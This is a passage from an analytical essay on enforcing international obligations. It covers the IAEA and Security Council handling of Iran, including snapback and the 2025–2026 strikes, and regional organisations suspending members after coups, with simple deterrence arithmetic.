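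Goldschmidt proposed resolutions for both South Korea and Egypt that would find noncompliance, praise the state's cooperation and inform the UN Security Council. He also wanted the Board to treat any special report on a single country as a report of noncompliance unless it stated otherwise. One objection is that IAEA staff might then put awkward cases in the annual safeguards report, which is less detailed and not public. Goldschmidt thinks staff would not risk covering up something that could later turn out to be serious.

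A more difficult problem is that South Korea came forward while preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol. If a voluntary disclosure put a country on the same list as Iraq, the next government to find old experiments in its files might keep quiet or refuse the protocol. Libya's treatment is only partly reassuring, because Libya was giving up a whole weapons programme to end its isolation, and South Korea had nothing comparable to gain. Still, a finding for information only seems a modest burden if it means treating like cases alike. By making no finding, the Board let Iran argue that the rules depended on who had broken them. Iran was already using that argument when Goldschmidt wrote, although there is little reason to think it would have opened its sites if the Board had been stricter with South Korea.

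## Iran: from a finding of breach to sanctions and war

The Security Council did nothing during Syria's fifteen years in breach, but governments tried to enforce Iran's obligations through sanctions, negotiation and military force. The IAEA's Board found Iran in breach and reported it to the Council, which imposed sanctions. A deal in 2015 lifted the sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear work. The sanctions came back in 2025. Israel and the United States first bombed Iran's nuclear sites that year, and did so again in 2026.

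### From disclosure to sanctions

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group named two secret nuclear sites in Iran, including a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Building the plant in secret was not clearly a breach, because the rules Iran had accepted did not require it to declare a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. But inspectors then learned that Iran had imported uranium without reporting it and had secretly tested centrifuges.

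The Board waited while Britain, France and Germany negotiated. In October 2003 Iran promised them it would suspend enrichment and accept the Additional Protocol. It resumed converting uranium in August 2005, and the Board found it noncompliant the following month. Iran restarted enrichment research in January 2006, and in February the Board voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted in favour. In response, Iran stopped applying the protocol, which left inspectors with less access than before.

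The Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment. When Iran refused, the Council imposed sanctions in December 2006 and tightened them three times by June 2010. The sanctions banned trade in nuclear and missile technology, barred sales of most heavy weapons to Iran and froze the assets of people and firms in the programme. Russia and China voted for all four resolutions, but Iran still expanded from a few hundred centrifuges in 2006 to about 19,000 in 2013. By then, in the earlier arithmetic model, the probability of a sanction (p) was close to 1, but the loss (S) was too small to change the government's mind. The loss grew in 2012, when the United States and the EU went further than the Council and cut Iran off from much of its oil income and from foreign banks.

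### The 2015 deal and its snapback clause

In July 2015 Iran reached a deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, stockpile at most 300 kg of it, take about two thirds of its centrifuges out of use and apply the Additional Protocol again. In January 2016 the other parties lifted the UN sanctions and most of their own nuclear-related ones.

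The Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, which also contained a "snapback" rule for restoring earlier sanctions. Any state taking part in the deal could notify the Council of an issue that it "believes" to be a significant failure to carry out the deal, even without a finding by the IAEA. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, and its president had to put one to a vote if no member did. If no such resolution passed, the earlier sanctions automatically applied again.

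A Security Council resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from a permanent member. Governments that want sanctions normally have to meet this requirement, so a single permanent member can protect an accused state. Under snapback, the governments that wanted to keep the sanctions lifted had to meet it instead. Russia and China therefore could not protect Iran with a veto, while Britain, France or the United States could restore the sanctions alone. The European Commission's first draft of the EU's conditionality regulation would have reversed the burden in a similar way. The power to use snapback would lapse with the rest of Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025.

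The United States left the deal in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. President Donald Trump objected that the main limits would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles. He restored American sanctions, which drove most foreign companies out of Iran. Iran observed the limits for another year and then exceeded them in stages. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and began enriching to 60% that April. Iran had lost much of the deal's economic benefits despite meeting its conditions, so it had less reason to believe the next offer, much like an EU candidate that doubts it will ever be admitted.

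In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members objected that a state which had left the deal could not claim the rights of a participant, and the UN did not treat the sanctions as restored.

### A finding of breach, then an attack

The Board's second finding, on 12 June 2025, concerned uranium traces that inspectors had detected at places Iran had never declared, and had little to do with the 2015 limits. The Board found that Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly with the investigation, as Cakirtekin (2026) reports. The Board did not report Iran to the Security Council that day. Doing so required another resolution, as Murphy (2026) explains in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

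Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next morning, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its last inspectors by the end of the month for their safety. Shortly before the attack, Iran had told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to let inspectors see it, according to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*. The bombing prevented the visit, and Iran has refused one since.

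Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. On 9 September 2025, IAEA head Rafael Grossi and Iranian foreign minister Abbas Araghchi signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could resume despite Iran's security concerns. Inspectors entered some undamaged sites but none of the bombed ones. That November, the IAEA's Board demanded information about the uranium "without delay", and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void, as Iran International reports.

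### Snapback in use

Britain, France and Germany gave notice under the snapback clause on 28 August 2025. They offered to postpone the deadline if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. They did not think the Cairo agreement went far enough, and they could not wait long because their power to restore the sanctions would expire in October. A time limit also weakened the EU's safeguard clauses against new members.

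On 19 September the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. Only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, with nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *10,001st Meeting*. A week later Russia and China proposed extending the relief for about six months. According to the United Nations' *10006th Meeting (PM)*, Pakistan argued that diplomacy needed more time and that sanctions would hurt ordinary Iranians, and Britain replied that Iran was defying the non-proliferation system. This proposal also got four votes. Both drafts were five short of the nine votes needed, so they would have failed even if no member had a veto. The sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time.

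Russia, China and Iran say the notice had no legal effect. They argue that the three European governments had broken the deal by keeping sanctions they were due to lift in 2023, and had not completed the deal's dispute-settlement procedure. Russia adds that Resolution 2231 ended the old sanctions in 2015 and expired in October 2025, according to a United Nations transcript from June 2026.

Under its own terms, Resolution 2231 would not expire if snapback had already restored the earlier sanctions, so whether it expired depends on whether the three governments were entitled to give notice. They had a better claim than the United States in 2020 because they had never left the deal. The clause also required only that a participant believed there was a significant failure, and Iran was enriching to 60% when the limit was 3.67%. The clause did not require the three governments to have kept all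 their own promises, though it is fair to complain that they had not.

The dispute has weakened the sanctions in practice. The EU, Britain, Japan and Turkey reimposed measures within about a week. Russia and China treat the sanctions as void, and in June 2026 eight Arab and Western governments were still urging other UN members to apply them, according to Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* (2026). Even if every country had complied, Iran would have kept much of its income, because the old UN resolutions never banned buying Iranian oil.

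The sanctions also need a committee to run them and an expert panel to investigate who breaks them. *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026) reports that Russia and China have effectively blocked the committee's work by denying that it legally exists. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed a renewal of the panel's mandate. According to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, France argued that the Council was obliged to renew the mandate because snapback had restored the resolution that created the panel. The United States accused Russia and China of stopping reports that would implicate them.

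Snapback prevented a veto of the sanctions' return, but permanent members could still veto the later decisions needed to run them. The negotiators could have prevented this too, for example by having the panel's mandate continue until the Council voted to end it. The United States now wants a group of willing governments to monitor the sanctions instead, according to Báo Mới's *Hội đồng Bảo an LHQ tranh luận về chương trình hạt nhân*. Such a group could publicize violations, but Russia and China would not have to give it information.

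### The referral of September 2026

Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and hit more nuclear facilities. When the Board met in June, inspectors had been unable to check the enriched uranium for almost a year.

| Date | Body | What members voted on | For, against, abstaining | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 June 2025 | IAEA Board | Finding Iran noncompliant | 19, 3, 11 | Passed |
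| 19 September 2025 | Security Council | Keeping the old sanctions lifted | 4, 9, 2 | Failed |
| 26 September 2025 | Security Council | Extending the relief | 4, 9, 2 | Failed |
| 10 June 2026 | IAEA Board | Demanding information and access | 21, 3, 10 | Passed |
| 9 September 2026 | IAEA Board | Reporting Iran to the Security Council | 23, 3, 8 | Passed |
| 17 September 2026 | Security Council | Renewing the sanctions panel | 11, 2, 2 | Vetoed |
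| 27 October 2026 | Security Council | Holding a meeting on Iran | 11, 2, 2 | Passed |

The IAEA Board found Iran in noncompliance in June 2025, a day before the first attack, over older secret sites. Its June 2026 resolution recalled that decision and regretted Iran's "continued failure to remedy its non-compliance over the past 12 months". Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) instead dates the finding to June 2026 and presents it as a result of Iran's refusal to admit inspectors to the bombed sites. That would place the breach after the attacks and make it easier for Iran to blame them. The later date has some basis, because in June 2026 the Board counted the missing information about declared uranium as part of the same noncompliance. Both failures lie behind the referral, but the attacks can excuse only the later one.

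Wells Griffith, the American ambassador to the IAEA, said the referral was needed to show that "safeguards obligations are not optional". Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, called it "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China could veto any new sanctions, according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Vaez was right about the first two months, when the referral's only formal result was the Council meeting of 27 October, at which Grossi reported on Iran. Russia and China voted against holding the meeting, as they had against the panel, but permanent members cannot veto a vote on procedure. Pakistan and Somalia abstained, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026).

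In 2006 the referral led to sanctions within eleven months because Russia and China also wanted to restrain Iran's programme. In 2026 the Board had stronger evidence of a problem and almost as many votes, but the Council was divided. The referral also came after snapback had restored the old sanctions, so only new ones could have added to the pressure.

### Did the attacks make inspection impossible?

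Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". At the November 2026 Board meeting, Iran, China and Russia made full inspections conditional on an end to the attacks, the removal of all threats and credible assurances that neither would recur, according to Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of 'Unprovoked Aggression'*. Iran also fears that the United States could use inspectors' information to choose targets. ABNA24's *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting* sets out this argument and quotes the reply from Britain, France, Germany and the United States. Citing Grossi, the four countries said that no technical obstacle remained and that inspectors had long been ready to return.

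The danger is real. Trump said in late October that his only question was whether to make a deal with Iran or "finish them off", according to NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access*. In November Asharq Al-Awsat carried an NBC News report that American and Iranian forces were still exchanging limited, mostly unannounced strikes. An inspector could reasonably refuse to enter a damaged tunnel under those conditions.

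But Iran's refusal goes further than the danger can explain. Grossi told the Council that Iran had also withheld information and access for facilities that nobody had attacked. The exception was the Bushehr power station, where inspectors were working in October. In July Rosemary DiCarlo, the UN's political affairs chief, had told the Council that the IAEA reported no inspections on the ground (DiCarlo (2026), in *USG DiCarlo urges constructive engagement towards peaceful resolution of Iran nuclear issue*). Iran could also send the overdue written accounts of its uranium without admitting anyone to a bombed site. Fear that the uranium would be targeted is a better explanation for the missing accounts than inability to send them, since an accurate account would show where the uranium is.

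Under the safeguards agreement, Iran must keep reporting even if it fears an attack. Grossi told the Council that a state cannot suspend its legal obligations on its own authority. If it could, any government with a hostile neighbour would have an excuse to shut inspectors out. Iran's strongest complaint is about unequal treatment rather than law. The United States bombed sites under IAEA safeguards and then co-sponsored the resolution against Iran, and the Security Council never condemned the attacks. This does not excuse the breach, but it helps explain why Iran sees little to gain from remedying it.

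### Force as enforcement

The attacks were by far the heaviest penalty Iran suffered while in breach, but they were not a step in the IAEA's procedure, because neither the Board nor the Security Council authorised them. Israel said it was defending itself against an imminent nuclear threat, while the Arms Control Association calls the strikes of June 2025 illegal. A few days into that war, Grossi said the IAEA had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

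The argument for force is that more than twenty years of findings, sanctions and talks had left Iran with a dangerous stock. The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. About 60% of that is the isotope uranium-235, and the agency treats 25 kg of it as roughly enough for one weapon:

440.9 × 0.6 / 25 ≈ 10.6.

France likewise told the Council that the stock could in theory supply about ten bombs. The strikes damaged the plants that could have enriched it further, and in October 2026 Grossi said remote monitoring had shown no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding them. Only the 2015 deal had reduced Iran's enrichment capacity on a similar scale.

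But inspectors lost track of the stock. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency cannot establish its size, composition or location. In November the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of the material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Grossi had said in June that most people believed the uranium was still near Isfahan, where it had been before the war, but Iran stores it in cylinders that fit easily on a lorry. Enriching natural uranium to 60% takes about 99% of the work needed to reach the 90% normally used in weapons, so a small hidden plant could do the remaining enrichment. Iran did not declare its plant at Isfahan until 2025, and the IAEA does not know exactly where it is or whether it holds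 nuclear material, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed*.

Whether the attacks were worth this loss of knowledge depends on what Iran would have done otherwise. If it was about to build a bomb, damaging the plants may have mattered more than watching the uranium. If it only wanted to be able to build one, the attacks stopped inspectors from checking its uranium stock and gave Iran a stronger reason to want a weapon. Nobody outside the Iranian government knows which is closer to the truth. The bombing of Syria's reactor had a similar result on a smaller scale, since the fuel survived and went unchecked.

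Force also did not bring Iran back into compliance, and the earlier model helps explain why. The model assumed that a state which complies suffers no sanction. Suppose instead that it might be attacked even then, with probability q. Its compliance reduces the expected loss only by the difference between the two probabilities, so it complies only if

(p − q)S ≥ C.

If an attack would mean a loss of 100 for a government, and the cost of compliance, C, is 3, whether the government complies depends on how much complying lowers the chance of attack. If that chance is 0.5 without compliance (p) and 0 with it (q), complying reduces the expected loss by 50, far more than enough to justify it. If q is 0.48, complying reduces the expected loss by only 2, which is less than C, so the government will not comply. Threatening a heavier attack strengthens the incentive to comply only if the government believes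 that complying makes an attack less likely.

Iran has reason to think that q is high. Israel attacked after Iran had agreed to a visit at Isfahan and two days before Iran was due to hold more talks with the United States. China described both rounds of strikes as coming in the middle of negotiations, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). Admitting inspectors may even raise q if inspections help an attacker find targets. But Iran was in breach at the time of both attacks, so it has never tested whether full compliance would have prevented them. By demanding assurances, Iran is in effect asking the United States and Israel to lower q before it complies. They could do so in return for access, but Iran may not believe them after the American exit in 2018.

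Grossi has suggested restoring inspections gradually through small technical steps. Iran could begin with the undamaged sites and a written account of its material, while the United States refrained from attacking during the visits. That would reduce the risk for both sides, but it might not settle what happened to the uranium. If inspectors count less than 440 kg, Iran can say that the rest lies under the rubble, and they may be unable to check.

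## Suspending members after coups

Regional organisations in Africa and Latin America suspend members much more readily than the EU does, usually after a coup. They act under democracy clauses, which say that a member loses rights if its government takes or keeps power unconstitutionally. Good Authority's *Exiting an international organization* counts 101 suspensions by international organisations of all kinds between 1939 and 2022. Almost 70% followed political backsliding, which here includes coups, seriously flawed elections and large reductions in human rights. Suspensions became more common from the late 1990s, peaked in 2013 and then declined.

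Few of these organisations vetted their members the way the EU does, and many states joined before the democracy clause existed. A coup therefore usually breaks a condition of staying in good standing rather than undoing a reform the state made to join. But the other members still have to act against an existing member, as they do in the EU.

### Four democracy clauses

The African Union (AU), which has 55 members, took its clause on unconstitutional changes of government from the Lomé Declaration of July 2000, which defined such a change as a coup, a takeover by mercenaries or rebels, or a government's refusal to hand over power after losing a free election. The AU adopted a charter in 2007, effective from 2012, that extended the definition to constitutional amendments that obstruct a democratic change of government. *Regional Organization Rules on Membership Suspension* (Hardt and Sasley,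 2018) traces the AU's power to suspend members to Article 30 of its founding treaty.

The other three organisations in the table are the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), the Organization of American States (OAS) and Mercosur, a South American trade bloc.

| Organisation and main texts | Trigger | Voting rule | Consequence | Terms of return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AU: Lomé Declaration (2000), charter (2007) | Coup, armed takeover, refusal to leave after an election defeat, or an amendment that blocks a change of government | Peace and Security Council of 15 states, by consensus or otherwise two thirds | No part in AU activities, and possible sanctions on the people responsible | Constitutional order restored. Coup leaders may not stand in the election that restores it |
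| ECOWAS: protocol (2001) | Democracy ended abruptly by any means, or massive human rights violations | Heads of state, normally by consensus, or a smaller council by two thirds | Up to suspension from all decision-making bodies. A 2012 act adds economic sanctions | Constitutional order restored |
| OAS: charter (2001) | Unconstitutional interruption of the democratic order, once diplomacy has failed | Two thirds of members, or 24 states | No part in OAS bodies, but obligations continue | Another two-thirds vote |
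| Mercosur: Ushuaia Protocol (1998) | Breakdown of the democratic order | Consensus of the other members | From exclusion from meetings to loss of trade rights | Democratic order fully restored |

In the AU and the OAS, a single ally cannot protect the accused government as it can under Article 7. Mercosur requires consensus, but among only a few states. If each voter had a 5% chance of shielding the accused, as in the earlier example, the four voters in Mercosur's case against Venezuela would reach consensus 81% of the time, compared with 26% for the EU's 26 voters.

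### Why a coup is easier to punish than a third term

Voting rules are only part of the explanation. A coup has a known date, and few people dispute that it happened. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2014) argue in *The Punishment Phase* that this lets an organisation demand the reversal of a specific event, in the weeks when the new rulers are least secure. There is no such moment when a government has abused rights for years. After a coup, the ousted president is also often alive and asking for help, and may still have ambassadors who represent the country abroad.

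Self-interest also matters, because every president who votes on a suspension has an army at home and so benefits from a rule against coups. Fewer want a rule against staying in office too long. In 2015, ECOWAS leaders considered limiting presidents to two terms but dropped the idea after Togo and the Gambia objected.

The AU's 2007 charter could in principle be applied to presidents who amend constitutions to stay in power, but by the end of 2025 the AU had not suspended any member over a constitutional amendment. In Guinea, President Alpha Condé introduced a new constitution in 2020 that let him run for a third term, and ECOWAS did not suspend the country. When soldiers overthrew him in September 2021, ECOWAS suspended Guinea within three days and demanded his release. Many Guineans celebrated the coup. An organisation that punishes a coup but ignores the constitutional change that preceded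 it can appear to be protecting presidents.

The rules of the Organization of American States (OAS) have a similar gap. In May 2021 El Salvador's parliament, which President Nayib Bukele's party controlled, dismissed the judges of the constitutional chamber. Their replacements let Bukele run for re-election despite a constitutional ban. This resembles what Fidesz and PiS did to the courts in Hungary and Poland. The OAS did not suspend El Salvador. Its Democratic Charter covers an "alteration" of the constitutional order, but prescribes diplomacy first and reserves suspension for an "interruption".

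One argument for this restraint is that a third term may have the approval of a court and a referendum, so punishing it means overruling a country's own institutions on what its constitution allows. Steininger (2021) adds that human rights bodies in Europe, the Americas and Africa have hesitated to suspend or expel members because they worry about the effect on the population and civil society. But both arguments are weaker when the president chose the judges, and concern for the population applies equally after a coup. Donno (2010), in *Who Is Punished?*, found that regional organisations vary greatly in whether they respond to violations at all, even in democratic regions.

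### Honduras and Venezuela

On 28 June 2009 soldiers seized the president of Honduras, Manuel Zelaya, and flew him to Costa Rica. He had been about to hold a poll on rewriting the constitution against Supreme Court orders, and his opponents thought he wanted to stay in power. The Organization of American States (OAS) gave the new government 72 hours to restore him and on 4 July suspended Honduras by 33 votes to none. Before the vote, the interim government said it would renounce the OAS charter, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) in *The Reputational Consequences of IO Membership Suspension for Democratic Backsliding*.

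Honduras held its scheduled election that November without Zelaya, and Porfirio Lobo took office in January 2010. The OAS kept the suspension in place until June 2011, a few days after an agreement allowed Zelaya to come home. The OAS had demanded that he be returned to office, but it obtained only his safe return to the country. The people who removed him only had to hold out for the seven months left in his term.

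Mercosur's suspension of Venezuela is a rare example of a suspension aimed at an elected leader. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas date it to 2016, but Mercosur acted twice, on different grounds. In December 2016 the four founding members suspended Venezuela because it had not kept the promise it made on joining to adopt the bloc's rules. Venezuela's foreign minister called this a coup attempt. In August 2017 the founding members invoked the democracy clause, after President Nicolás Maduro had organised the election of a new assembly to bypass the parliament that his opponents controlled. In August 2025 Venezuela was still suspended and Maduro was still in office.

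The OAS had the same evidence but more voting members. In June 2018, 19 of them supported a resolution that rejected Maduro's re-election and opened the way to suspension, but suspension itself needs 24 votes. Several of the states that abstained had bought Venezuelan oil on easy credit. This fits the results summarised in the replication data for von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's 2019 article, which covers 1980 to 2010. They found that members tend to protect states with large oil reserves, and that large organisations and strict voting rules lead to fewer suspensions.

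A small bloc can reach consensus more easily, but it can also use a suspension clause for other purposes. In June 2012 Mercosur suspended Paraguay after the Paraguayan senate removed President Fernando Lugo in a trial that gave him two hours to defend himself. The senate had refused for years to approve Venezuela's membership in Mercosur. With Paraguay suspended, the other three members admitted Venezuela a month later.

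### Chad, Gabon and the coups of 2025

Chad's president, Idriss Déby, died in April 2021 from wounds he received while visiting troops fighting rebels. The constitution provided for the speaker of parliament to take over and for an election within 90 days. Instead, a council of generals under Déby's son Mahamat dissolved parliament and suspended the constitution. The AU did not suspend Chad. It asked for an election within eighteen months and said that members of the military council should not stand. Mahamat Déby extended the transition by two years and won the election of May 2024, and the AU took no action over either the extension or his candidacy.

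The AU's founding treaty covers any government that comes to power by unconstitutional means, which includes Chad's military council. The AU could argue that nobody had overthrown an elected president, and the speaker of parliament reportedly declined to become interim president. But Chad's army was fighting jihadists across the region, its neighbours feared that the state would collapse, and Chad held one of the fifteen seats on the Peace and Security Council. These facts explain the AU's leniency better than the wording of the clause does.

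The African Union (AU) suspended Gabon in August 2023, a day after General Brice Oligui Nguema overthrew President Ali Bongo. Oligui then held a referendum on a new constitution, stood for president in April 2025 and won about 95% of the vote. The AU readmitted Gabon at the end of that month, even though its 2007 charter bars coup leaders from standing in the election that restores constitutional order. The AU had likewise readmitted Egypt in 2014, after the election of Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, the general who had removed the previous president.

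Sudan's case shows that readmission is not automatic. The AU suspended Sudan in October 2021, two days after a coup by General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, and civil war followed in 2023. In February 2026 Egypt, then chair of the Peace and Security Council, argued for Sudan's return, but the council declined, as Pan-African News Wire's *African Peace and Security Council Declines to Lift Sudan’s AU Suspension* (2026) reports. A diplomat told PressAfrik that elections had to come first (*Union africaine*). In the same week Sudan returned to IGAD, an East African bloc it had left in 2024 over a mediation attempt.

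Two more coups followed in late 2025. In October soldiers in Madagascar joined protests against President Andry Rajoelina. He fled, and their colonel took power. The AU suspended Madagascar almost at once, as it had in 2009, when the same army unit helped Rajoelina into office. On 26 November soldiers in Guinea-Bissau detained President Umaro Sissoco Embaló and stopped the publication of election results. ECOWAS suspended the country the next day and told the soldiers to let the electoral commission finish, according to Ulebor (2025), in *ECOWAS suspends Guinea-Bissau after coup*. It also demanded Embaló's release. The opposition candidate, Fernando Dias da Costa, claimed that he had won and that Embaló had organised the takeover, which Embaló denied. If Dias was right, the demand for Embaló's release helped the man behind the coup, and the important demand was the one for the results.

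### How ECOWAS lost three members

ECOWAS went beyond suspension in Mali, where soldiers took power in August 2020 and again in May 2021. In January 2022, after the junta proposed to postpone elections by several years, ECOWAS closed its members' borders with Mali, stopped most trade and froze the government's money at the regional central bank. Mali soon defaulted on some of its debts. In July 2022 ECOWAS lifted these measures in return for a promise of elections by March 2024. The junta never held them, and in July 2025 its leader, Assimi Goïta, gave himself a renewable five-year term. The EU later accepted a promise in the same way when it released Poland's frozen money, but Mali's government did not want to keep its promise.

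Burkina Faso had two coups in 2022. ECOWAS suspended it but did not impose economic sanctions. On 26 July 2023, the presidential guard in Niger detained the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum, and General Abdourahamane Tiani took over. Four days later, ECOWAS gave the soldiers a week to restore Bazoum and said it might otherwise use force. It closed the borders, halted trade and financial transactions, and froze Niger's assets in regional banks. Nigeria, which supplied most of Niger's electricity, cut off the supply.

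Mali and Burkina Faso said they would treat an attack on Niger as a declaration of war against them. Nigeria would have had to provide most of the troops, and its senate opposed an invasion. The deadline passed on 6 August. ECOWAS then ordered its standby force to prepare, but never sent it. The AU suspended Niger on 22 August without endorsing the use of force.

In September the three juntas signed a mutual defence pact, the Alliance of Sahel States. ECOWAS had already suspended all three, so they could not protect each other with vetoes, as Hungary and Poland had, and promised troops instead. On 28 January 2024 they announced that they were leaving ECOWAS, which they accused of imposing inhumane sanctions, serving foreign powers and failing to help them against jihadists. A month later ECOWAS lifted most of its sanctions on Niger, although the junta still held Bazoum. The three states still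 left on 29 January 2025, after the year's notice that the ECOWAS treaty requires.

Niger's people suffered most from the sanctions. The government cut its 2023 budget by 40% and missed more than $500 million in debt payments, while food became more expensive and power cuts spread. By leaving ECOWAS, all three states gave up their votes in it, and their citizens lost access to its court, which had ordered Bazoum's release in December 2023. But the three kept the currency they share with five ECOWAS members, and ECOWAS told its remaining members to keep recognising their passports and admitting their goods under the old terms. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) finds that countries which leave an organisation receive worse risk ratings but on average suffer limited material losses.

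When the three countries left, ECOWAS lost about 76 million of its 446 million people and more than half of its territory, but less than a tenth of its economic output. It also lost its remaining influence over when they would hold elections, and a framework for fighting jihadists who cross from them into Benin, Togo and Nigeria. Tiani still governed Niger in September 2026, with Bazoum in detention, according to New Vision's *AU condemns foiled mutiny in Niger* (2026). Soldiers had just tried to overthrow Tiani, who had himself taken power by force, and the AU condemned them for trying to take power that way.

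The sanctions probably brought forward the departure of Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso from ECOWAS and made it easier to defend at home. The threat of invasion gave the three states a common enemy and a reason for their pact, and Mali and Niger had both been blockaded. But Burkina Faso left too, although it had only been suspended. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, think the three withdrew to save face after their suspensions. All three juntas also wanted to stay in power without an election, and ECOWAS would have kept asking for one. It is less clear, then, that milder treatment would have kept them in, at least on terms that included elections.

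ECOWAS's unfulfilled threat against Niger was a separate mistake, because it announced a deadline before it knew whether its members would fight. By then, Niger's army had united behind Tiani. When soldiers in Benin announced on television in December 2025 that they had taken power, the president was still free and asked for help. Nigerian jets struck the mutineers the same day, ECOWAS ordered troops into the country, and the coup failed. Force was much easier to use in Benin, where it supported a government that still held most of the capital.

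The AU has suspended the three states but not expelled them, so it can still offer to reinstate them. The AU Commission's chair, Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, travelled to Bamako in July 2026 to seek Mali's return to constitutional rule through diplomacy, according to Afriquinfos' *Dialogue UA-Mali* (2026).

### Does suspension restore elected government?

Good Authority reports that almost 80% of suspended countries eventually return to the organisation that suspended them, compared with half of those that withdraw. Return depends on the organisation's decision as much as the country's conduct, so the rate is not a clear measure of success. Gabon counts as a return, and so does Syria, which the Arab League readmitted in 2023 with Bashar al-Assad still in power.

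The 2024 draft by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas tests the effects more directly, using a dataset of 104 suspensions across 534 organisations between 1939 and 2022. For 1984 to 2017, it compares suspensions with a commercial index that rates each country's political risk from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. Suspension was associated with a score 2.7 points lower, or 18% of a standard deviation. The rating for investment conditions fell by 12% of a standard deviation, though this result disappeared in a stricter test. Poorer states accounted for the losses, as did regimes between democracy and autocracy. Suspended states were also more likely to face sanctions from others later. For example, ECOWAS and the AU suspended Guinea-Bissau in April 2012, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions in May.

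Researchers found no effect of suspension after a coup on a country's level of democracy, the time until its next election or the intensity of civil war. Human rights were worse during suspensions, but the researchers think this more likely reflects the aftermath of the coup than the suspension itself.

The effects of a suspension are hard to separate from those of the coup that caused it, since the two usually occur within days of each other and a coup alone would alarm investors. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas control for this with a yes-or-no measure of political backsliding, but it counts a coup the same as a one-point fall in a human rights score. If coups frighten investors more than other backsliding does and also lead to more suspensions, some of the 2.7 points are due to the coups.

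The lack of effect on democracy is easier to believe because it agrees with the earlier arithmetic model. After a coup in Africa, the probability of a sanction is close to 1. But for a general who has just overthrown a president, complying means giving up power and perhaps going to prison. Losing a seat at AU meetings is trivial by comparison, and even the blockade of Niger was not enough to force compliance.

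Another problem is that organisations do not suspend states at random. In the study's data, countries are less likely to be suspended if they are richer, have more oil or are allied with a regional power. Powerful states have alternatives to the organisation, and the organisation depends on them for money. The AU's suspension of Egypt in 2013 is an exception, but the AU acted alone, and several Arab governments congratulated the new president.

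This selection can hide a real effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 weak states and 20 strong ones have coups. Without suspension, 30% of the weak states and 60% of the strong ones return to elected government within three years, and suspension raises either chance by ten percentage points. If organisations suspend 16 of the weak states but only 4 of the strong ones, the share of suspended states that recover is

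(16 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.7) / 20 = 46%,

and the share of the others is

(4 × 0.3 + 16 × 0.6) / 20 = 54%.

Suspended states did worse than the others even though suspension helped every kind of state, so simply comparing the two groups understates its effect. Results can also overstate the effect. A poor country that depends on foreign aid may give in to pressure that a richer one would ignore, and in that case results from mostly weak states would exaggerate the effect of suspension on a strong one.

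Deterrence is even harder to measure, since a clause that worked perfectly would leave no suspensions to study. A statistical comparison of 40 regional organisations found fewer coups and less backsliding among members of organisations with democracy clauses, but this may be because governments that feel secure are the most willing to sign them. Africa had ten successful coups between August 2020 and November 2025, not counting Chad, all in countries covered by the AU's clause, though there might have been more without it. An officer planning a coup now can see that Oligui's country was suspended for twenty months and then readmitted with him as president. The AU could make a coup less attractive by enforcing its charter's existing ban on coup leaders standing for election.

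## Leaving the treaty to escape enforcement

Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger responded to suspension by leaving ECOWAS. Most treaties allow members to leave, which limits what sanctions can achieve, because a government can leave if it would lose more from a sanction than from leaving.

In the earlier arithmetic model, B was a government's yearly gain from membership and S its loss from a sanction. Let L be any further loss that leaving would bring, such as trade restrictions by former partners. A member that stays and suffers the sanction ends up with B − S, and one that leaves ends up with −L. It will leave if S is larger than B + L, so no sanction can harm it more than that. The condition for compliance, pS ≥ C, becomes

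p × min(S, B + L) ≥ C.

With B = 10, C = 3 and L = 0, a sanction of 50 deters no better than a sanction of 10, and the probability p must be at least 0.3 in either case. If leaving would bring a further loss of 20 (L = 20), increasing the sanction adds deterrence up to 30, and at that level a probability of 0.1 is enough. Heavier penalties therefore add no deterrence against a member that can leave at little loss, unless they continue after it has left.

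### When leaving is a real option

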